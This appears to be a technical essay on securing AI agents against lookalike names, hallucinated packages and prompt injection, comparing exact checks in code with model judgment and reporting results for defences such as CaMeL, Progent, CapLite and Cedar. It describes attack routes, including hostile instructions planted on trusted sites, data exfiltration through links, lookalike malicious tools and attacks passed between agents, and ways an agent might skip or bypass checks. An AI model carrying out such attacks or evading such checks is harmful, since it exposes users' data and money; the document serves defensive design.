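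PyPI, the Python registry, has a similar weakness in its support for GitLab, a rival to GitHub. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that if someone deletes a GitLab username and another person recreates it, PyPI will accept the new owner's tokens as valid. PyPI has some protection against this kind of takeover, but its documentation leaves GitLab users to guard against it themselves.

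A permanent identifier wouldn't have prevented a related attack on Red Hat in 2026. More than 30 packages under the company's `@redhat-cloud-services` name passed every check even though they carried code that stole passwords. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that npm checked the repository and the filename but accepted any branch, meaning any parallel version of the project's code. The attacker used a throwaway branch instead of the main one, which Red Hat protected.

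#### An approved site carries strangers' content

A domain can give outsiders a way in even while its rightful owner controls it. Companies often let coding agents reach github.com, npm's registry and docs.google.com because ordinary work depends on them. PromptArmor points out that anyone can publish on GitHub or npm, so an agent may find an attacker's instructions on those sites or follow hostile instructions to upload private data to them. Anyone can also create a form on docs.google.com, and an agent can submit information to an attacker's form just by opening a prepared link.

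The domain check gives the right answer in all of these cases, but the security decision depends on who wrote the page or who will receive the data. A longer identifier sometimes helps. For example, a company can approve a single repository instead of all of GitHub if its software can filter by path as well as host. Many network filters can read only the host because encryption hides the rest of the address.

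### "The package exists" and "this is the package meant"

Before installing a package that a model has suggested, a program can check whether the name exists in the package registry. This check blocks the installation only while the name is unregistered, so an attacker can make it pass by registering the name.

The package name `react-codeshift` shows that an existence check can't establish whether a package is the right one. Two real tools have similar names, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, and a model apparently merged them. The invented name spread into instructions for AI agents, which tried to run it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered the name before anyone else did. An existence check would have rejected the package before he registered it and approved it afterwards, even though the registration didn't change which tool anyone needed.

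Popularity isn't much better evidence. Aikido also describes an earlier experiment in which a researcher, Lanyado, registered `huggingface-cli`, another package name that models had invented. The harmless package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the installation command into one of its public projects. A program that required a minimum number of downloads might well have approved it.

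An identity check must compare the name presented with the name meant, not just confirm that the presented name exists. OpenSourceMalware found six malicious packages from a single npm account, five of which posed as tools for AI developers. One was `anthropic-toolkit`, which imitated Anthropic's real package, `@anthropic-ai/sdk`. Another was `@langgraphjs/toolkit`, which resembled the real `@langchain/langgraph`. Developers could install all six, so an existence check would have passed them. An exact comparison with the real names would have rejected the imitations, which aren't even close misspellings.

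An exact check in code requires a record of the genuine name. If a user asks an agent to "install the Anthropic toolkit", the request contains no package name, so the agent has to work out which package the user means. Code can then confirm that the agent installs the package it chose, but can't confirm that this is the package the user meant.

### How a bug in code differs from a model's error

Programmers can usually reproduce a check's failure from one example. The link that defeated Browser Use's allowlist did so every time, so the developers could find the responsible line, change it and confirm that the link no longer worked. They can also keep the example as a test to run after every change to the code. The copy of the tests at Glama contains more than 30 cases, including several "@" decoys, `notexample.com` and `www.google.evil.com`. One test confirms that `https://user:password@example.com`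 still works, to guard against a fix that blocks legitimate links.

A single fix can also protect every user who installs it. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), the advisory for the Claude Code flaw, reported that users with automatic updates already had the fix. Users who updated manually were exposed until they installed it.

A language model has no such line to correct. Its answer can change with the wording of the prompt, as it did in the domain tests, and sometimes between two identical requests. If a model accepts a lookalike, a developer can add a warning to the prompt or train the model further. But retesting that name gives little evidence of how the model will treat other names, or the same name in a longer conversation. The change may also make the model reject genuine names it used to accept.

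Attackers also benefit from the consistency of code. A link that passes a faulty check on one machine will pass on every machine with the same version and settings, and if the software is open source, the attacker can study the check in advance. A model that approves a given lookalike one time in twenty is harder to exploit with a single attempt, though not with hundreds, and its owner can't remove a known weakness as cleanly as a bug in code.

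Tests also catch only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. The flaws in Browser Use and Claude Code both involved well-known features of web addresses, and both reached users. But web addresses follow a written standard, so a programmer can write a test for each part of it. An instruction such as "use only our usual suppliers" has no such standard, and a model can misapply it in ways that nobody could list beforehand.

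## Which checks belong in code, and what should the model still judge?

A model that accepts only one lookalike name in a thousand gives little protection against an attacker who can try a thousand of them. If the model accepts each lookalike with probability *p*, and the attacker tries *k* of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that the model refuses them all. With *p* at 0.1%, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time with 100 names, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. Limiting the number of attempts helps less than it seems to, since an attacker can often buy access to the same model and test names in private.

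The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker can't learn from one attempt which name to try next. Real errors probably cluster. If the whole 0.1% came from one kind of misspelling that the model always accepts, an attacker could fail thousands of times without trying that kind, but would succeed every time after finding it.

Testing can't easily rule out such a weakness. If a model makes no errors in *n* random trials, its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but only for names chosen in the same way as the test names. In *ClaimMirage*, Llama 3.3 70B flagged the basic imitations of all 64 brands, which alone would suggest an error rate below 5%. After the researchers added "not-impersonating" to the names, the model let through imitations of at least 59 of those brands.

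A correct comparison in code rejects every name that is not on the list, no matter how many attempts someone makes. Code can contain bugs, but a developer can find and remove them.

### A rule for dividing the work

A check belongs in code when the right answer depends only on data the code can hold. The question "is this the right one?" can mean five things, and this rule gives different results for them.

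Code can determine whether two identifiers are the same string, have the same canonical form or share a registrable domain. These checks need only the approved name, the conversion rules and a list of public suffixes.

It is harder to tell whether the same party controls two names, because the names don't show who controls them. Code can check this if there is a record of ownership, such as a company's list of its own domains. Without a record, a model can gather clues and suggest an owner, but a person should confirm the owner before the name goes on an allowlist.

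Deciding whether a party is suitable for a task usually takes judgment, but code can often handle part of the decision. For example, if only one provider should ever receive payroll files, the company can keep a separate allowlist for payroll uploads.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for a customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 (74%). All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as confirming that `user == ticket.user` before cancelling a ticket. The share was lowest for the medical assistant (34 of 57), whose rules a language model had written for the study. The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation and common sense.

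Some rules fall between exact checks and judgment calls, and making them exact enough for code can block legitimate requests. One rule barred the agent from offering compensation unless the user explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

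The model can also review whatever passes the code's check. It should be able to refuse a payment to an approved address, but not to approve a payment to an unapproved one. Then an email that persuades the model still can't get money sent to an unapproved address. The drawback is more false rejects, because the model's mistaken refusals add to the code's.

### Choosing an identifier that lasts

An exact comparison is only as reliable as the identifier it uses. Someone else can take over a display name, a repository name or an expired domain. A permanent identifier avoids this problem because nobody can rename or reassign it. Examples include the numeric ID that a service gives each account and a file's SHA-256 hash, which is computed from the file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

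These identifiers protect against different attacks. The repository's permanent ID did not help in the Red Hat attack, because the attacker published from the genuine repository. A company that installed only packages with approved hashes would have refused the malicious releases, since changed files have different hashes. It would also have refused every legitimate update until someone approved the new hash.

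A digital signature shows who approved a piece of content. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the content hasn't changed since. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a shopping system in which the merchant sends the agent a signed checkout that states the products, amount, currency and payee. The payment processor verifies that the authorisation belongs to that checkout before it pays. Changing the payee would invalidate the signature. But a fraudulent shop can sign its own checkout, so the agent's software also needs a trusted record of which key belongs to the shop the user chose.

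The table applies the rule to six kinds of identifier.

| Identifier | What code compares | Evidence of who is behind it | What the model may judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Host or registrable domain, again after every redirect | The company's record of approved domains and their owners | Whether the page is useful or its content suspicious |
| Package | Registry, full name, version and file hash | Publisher's signature, tied to a permanent repository ID | Which package suits the job, and whether its code looks harmful |
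| Payee | Whole account number or wallet address | Confirmation through contact details already on file | Which supplier an invoice refers to, and whether the bill makes sense |
| Tool | Server address, exact tool name and a hash of the description | The server's certificate and an administrator's approval | Which approved tool suits the task |
| User | Permanent account ID | A verified login, not a display name or a claim in a message | What the user wants |
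| File | Hash, or a permanent file ID if the contents may change | Signature, or the storage system's record of the author | Whether the contents are relevant and credible |

Hashing a tool's description makes it possible to detect when a server keeps the tool's name but changes the instructions in the description. The hash won't reveal a change in the program behind the tool, just as a blockchain address won't reveal that an administrator has replaced a contract's code.

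### One payment, step by step

A user asks an agent to pay the July invoice from Harrow Print, a fictional supplier. The invoice arrives by email, and an attacker has replaced the supplier's wallet address with a lookalike. A safe design lets the model choose the supplier by a handle, a short label that stands for a stored record, without working with the address itself.

1. When the company first hired Harrow Print, an employee confirmed its address by phone and stored it under the handle `payee_17`, with a limit of $5,000 per payment.
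2. The agent's software gives the model a list of suppliers' names and handles, but no addresses.
3. The model reads the invoice and proposes paying $1,200 to `payee_17`. The payment tool has no field for an address and rejects any handle that isn't on the list.
4. Code looks up `payee_17` and puts the stored address into the transaction.
5. A separate signing service, the only program with the wallet's key, compares the whole recipient address with the stored record and checks the amount against the limit. If both are acceptable, it signs.

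The lookalike address never enters the transaction. The model doesn't type the address, so it can't miscopy or silently correct it. Code can also compare the address on the invoice with the stored one. A difference means either fraud or a new account, so someone should call the supplier on the number already on file before changing the record.

The model can still make a reference error by choosing `payee_18`, or by accepting a fake invoice in Harrow Print's name. In both cases the money goes to a party the company has approved, so the company has a better chance of getting it back. Code can also reduce these errors, for example by requiring each invoice to match an open purchase order.

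*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested a similar design for agents that run on small models. The model plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any emails or web pages. When it needs a value such as a recipient, it picks from numbered candidates instead of writing one itself. Code then allows the action only if every recipient, amount, account and destination exactly matches something the user stated or confirmed.

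In Xu and colleagues' system, the code that enforced an exact match provided the security, while having the model pick values from a list made the agent slightly more useful. When they removed the enforcing code, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they let the model write values instead of picking them, no attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 25.6% to 23.6%.

The candidate list also has to come from a trusted source. In another test, Xu and colleagues planted a false record that matched the user's description of the genuine one. The attack succeeded in 49 of 104 attempts against unprotected agents and in none against CapLite, which accepts an identifier only if the user's request contains it. In the Harrow Print example, allowing only employees to add suppliers provides the equivalent protection.

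Handles can also keep sensitive data away from the model. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a gateway stores sensitive tool output and gives the agent an unpredictable reference ID with a short summary. Trusted software later replaces the ID with the real value.

### Why the agent must not be able to skip the check

A developer could instead give the model a tool called `check_payee` and tell it to call the tool before every payment. This is weaker, even if the tool compares addresses perfectly. The model may fail to call it late in a long task. It may check one address and pay another, or get a negative result and pay anyway because of an urgent email. If the model skips the check 1% of the time, an attacker will look for the conditions that cause it to skip.

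The program that carries out the action should therefore run the check itself. Ghosh states explicitly that the wallet guard's guarantee applies only if the guard holds the signing key, because an agent with the key could call the wallet's unguarded function directly.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway blocks every tool call unless a rule permits it. It also edits the list of tools the model receives, removing any that the rules would always block. But the gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can also run commands on a machine with internet access may be able to bypass it.

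### What these designs achieve and what they cost

Most published measurements concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. They show how well code can restrict a misled agent and how much useful work the restrictions prevent, but not how often a lookalike name gets through.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program that sets out the tool calls. The other reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can apply rules before each call, such as not emailing private data to people who aren't authorised to read it. A hostile email can affect a summary, but it can't add a payment to the program.

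In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents, using five models and 949 attacks on each. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. For example, a coordinating agent copied text from a hostile website into its message to a second agent, which treated the message as a trusted request. When the researchers sent such data through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded.

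On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the agents' success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's optional rules about who may receive data, so these results measure the effect of separating instructions from data, without any allowlist.

#### Progent

Progent's rules are closer to an exact identity check. A rule can allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`, and code blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Code then checks whether a change would allow any new action. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

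In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o both act as the agent and write the rules that code enforced. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, Slack and travel tasks, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent stayed about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of genuine ones. The code enforced the rules correctly, but GPT-4o had written rules that allowed these lookalikes. Rules written by people reduced the rate to zero.

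Xu and colleagues ran several defences on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and made 13,935 attacks on each defence:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent let through at least one attack on 14 of the 15 models because the models wrote rules that were too broad. Larger models did not solve this, and within the Qwen3 family the share of attacks that got past Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. With CaMeL, models often wrote programs that didn't run, so the agent failed the task but stayed safe. Xu and colleagues designed CapLite, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing, but the pattern makes sense because code that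 enforces a model's rules also enforces any mistakes in them.

CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agents. Exact matching explains only part of this. In 43% of the failures, the model's initial plan left out a necessary action. Requests for the user to confirm a value caused 8% to 12% of failures, and each one counted as a failure because the test had no user to answer it.

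Hong and colleagues found no such loss when they added hand-written checks to agents with a narrow job. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because each blocked action returned an error message showing what to fix. This suggests that restricting what an agent may plan reduces task completion more than comparing identifiers does.

#### Cedar and other policy languages

A policy language lets an organisation write its rules separately from the agent's code. In March 2026, AWS announced that customers could control agents with Cedar, its open-source policy language (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it.

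In an example from AWS, a customer can get a bulk discount if their tier is "Platinum" and the order contains at least 50 items. The tier comes from the customer's login token, which the model can't change. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the model could enter 50 items when the customer ordered five. A separate check against the order database would catch that error.

Writing the rules as code is the difficult part. Mondl, Maisel and Brock used language models to translate 88 written rules for a medical records agent into Cedar, a policy language (*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, 2026). Hong and colleagues had coded only 23 of the same rules by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent, the Cedar rules blocked every adversarial run that tried to change a record.

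The rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record during an ordinary task. The two rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. A live agent could have learned to do this, but these runs were recordings, so the agent couldn't respond to a refusal. The results therefore show that the rules are strict, but don't show that they can separate safe actions from harmful ones. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn protection off completely if it is too restrictive.

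### Checking an exact link before opening it

OpenAI uses an exact comparison to answer a narrower question than whether a website is trustworthy. An attacker can trick an agent into opening a link such as `https://attacker.example/collect?data=` with the user's private information added to the end. The request itself sends the data to the attacker, even if the agent types nothing into the page.

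OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on links that an agent opens automatically. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, builds an index of public web addresses. Before the agent opens a link, code looks for its exact address in that index. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. If there is no match, the agent tries another website or the user gets a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the system can show the user the information it would send and ask for confirmation.

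The whole address has to match, because the secret may be in the path or the query. OpenAI decided against relying only on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere, and a short list would cause so many warnings that users would learn to ignore them.

This check follows the rule for dividing the work, because the index contains everything needed to decide whether an address was already public. OpenAI says explicitly that the check doesn't establish whether a page's content is trustworthy, and a phishing page at `exampel.com` will pass if the crawler has recorded its address. An agent that may use only `example.com` still needs an allowlist. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks the check stops or how often it interrupts users.

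### Letting the model suggest and code verify

A detector that searches all newly registered domains for lookalikes can't rely on an allowlist, because the brand each name might imitate isn't known in advance. Infoblox, a network security company, uses a language model to estimate whether a new domain is a lookalike and suggest the likely targets. For popular domains, the model was right at least 91% of the time.

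It did worse with less common names. For example, it wrongly classified `netgeek.com` as an imitation of `netgear.com` or `geeksquad.com`. Infoblox now compares each suggestion using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Its modified version of this measure correctly distinguished `netgeek.com` from both suggested targets.

The modification matters because ordinary edit distance would score both pairs the same. Turning "netgeek" into "netgear" takes two substitutions, and turning "amzn" into "amazon" takes two insertions. Infoblox's measure still rated `amzn.com` as close to `amazon.com`, and the names are similar, but Amazon owns both domains. The software establishes common ownership by comparing registration records and certificates. The two domains have the same registrar and name servers and share a certificate, so Infoblox doesn't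 raise an alert. Shared name servers alone would be weak evidence, since unrelated customers of one hosting company often have the same ones.

The model can identify targets that a string comparison would miss. It suggested `apple.com` as the target of `maps-iphone.cloud`, although that name contains neither "apple" nor a misspelling of it. A strict limit on edit distance would discard this correct suggestion along with the mistakes, so Infoblox also considers the model's confidence, ownership records and sometimes the site's content. Confidence is a rough guide, because the model's score for the same domain can vary by up to three points out of ten.

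The model's explanations can also be wrong when its answers are right. It correctly matched `infobiox.com` to `infoblox.com`, but its explanation gave "x" instead of "i" as the letter that replaced the "l". A program could reliably show an analyst which character changed.

This division of work suits a detector because a mistake usually leads to an unnecessary alert or a missed warning. It would be unsafe for approving payments, where the model's suggestion should never be enough to add a payee.

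### Will better models make these checks unnecessary?

Models are becoming harder to mislead. Hong and colleagues found that 52% of customer-service runs broke a rule with GPT-4o, compared with 20% with GPT-5. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried, even without the CaMeL defense. Anthropic reports that none of an outside evaluator's 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code in auto mode succeeded with any of the three Claude models tested.

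These are good results, but they can't rule out a small error rate. If the 720 attempts were independent, they would suggest a rate below about 0.4%. But the evaluator repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so a more cautious calculation uses 72 trials and gives a limit of about 4%. The evaluator had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who worked directly against the newer models might do better.

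For an exact identity check, a better model can at best match correct code, and it will cost more to run. A better model is more useful for work that code can't do, such as working out which supplier an invoice refers to. It may also lose less performance under the restrictions, as CaMeL's smaller effect on the strongest models suggests.

### New parties, upkeep and careless approvals

An allowlist blocks every legitimate party that nobody has added yet, which is a serious problem for an agent that searches the web. Ghosh's guard has the same problem, even though it measures a transaction's effects. A genuine bridge takes the wallet's money and returns nothing immediately, just as a fake one does, so the guard refuses the genuine one too unless someone has approved it.

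One remedy is to apply the strictest list only to actions that can do serious harm. An agent with no passwords or private data to leak can read unfamiliar websites fairly freely, but still need an approved recipient for every payment. When it finds a new supplier, it can submit the name, the proposed address and its evidence to a person, who decides whether to add the supplier to the list. A small test payment is not sufficient evidence, because an attacker can exploit it, as happened with the victim's first small payment in the $70 million address poisoning theft.

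Lists also take work to maintain, and neglected ones tend to become too broad. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command.

Companies can reduce this work by using records they already keep, such as supplier accounts, staff directories and lists of installed packages. Software can also check the rules. AWS's analysis tool finds rules that can never apply, such as one requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", and shows whether an edit would permit more than before. In one AWS example, an added condition seems to make a rule stricter but narrows an exception, so the rule allows more orders. The tool can't detect whether an approved domain has expired or a supplier has closed,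 so each entry still needs an owner and a review date.

Someone has to approve exceptions, and people often do this badly. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may therefore review each request more carefully if they are asked less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although this may also be because plans give them more to disagree with.

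Progent shows how code can reduce how often a user is asked for approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of its rule changes would have allowed something new and so needed approval. Shi and colleagues' main result, a 1.0% attack success rate, came from approving all of these changes automatically to imitate a careless user. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and every such change. Careless approval therefore removed little of the protection in that test, because the rules still blocked most of what the attackers wanted.

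The wording of the question probably matters too, because "Allow this payment?" makes it easy to say yes quickly. A more useful prompt would state that the address is new, show where it differs from the one on file for Harrow Print, and require a second employee to confirm it by phone. The extra effort makes sense for a change to the list because a lookalike added by mistake will pass every later check until someone removes it.
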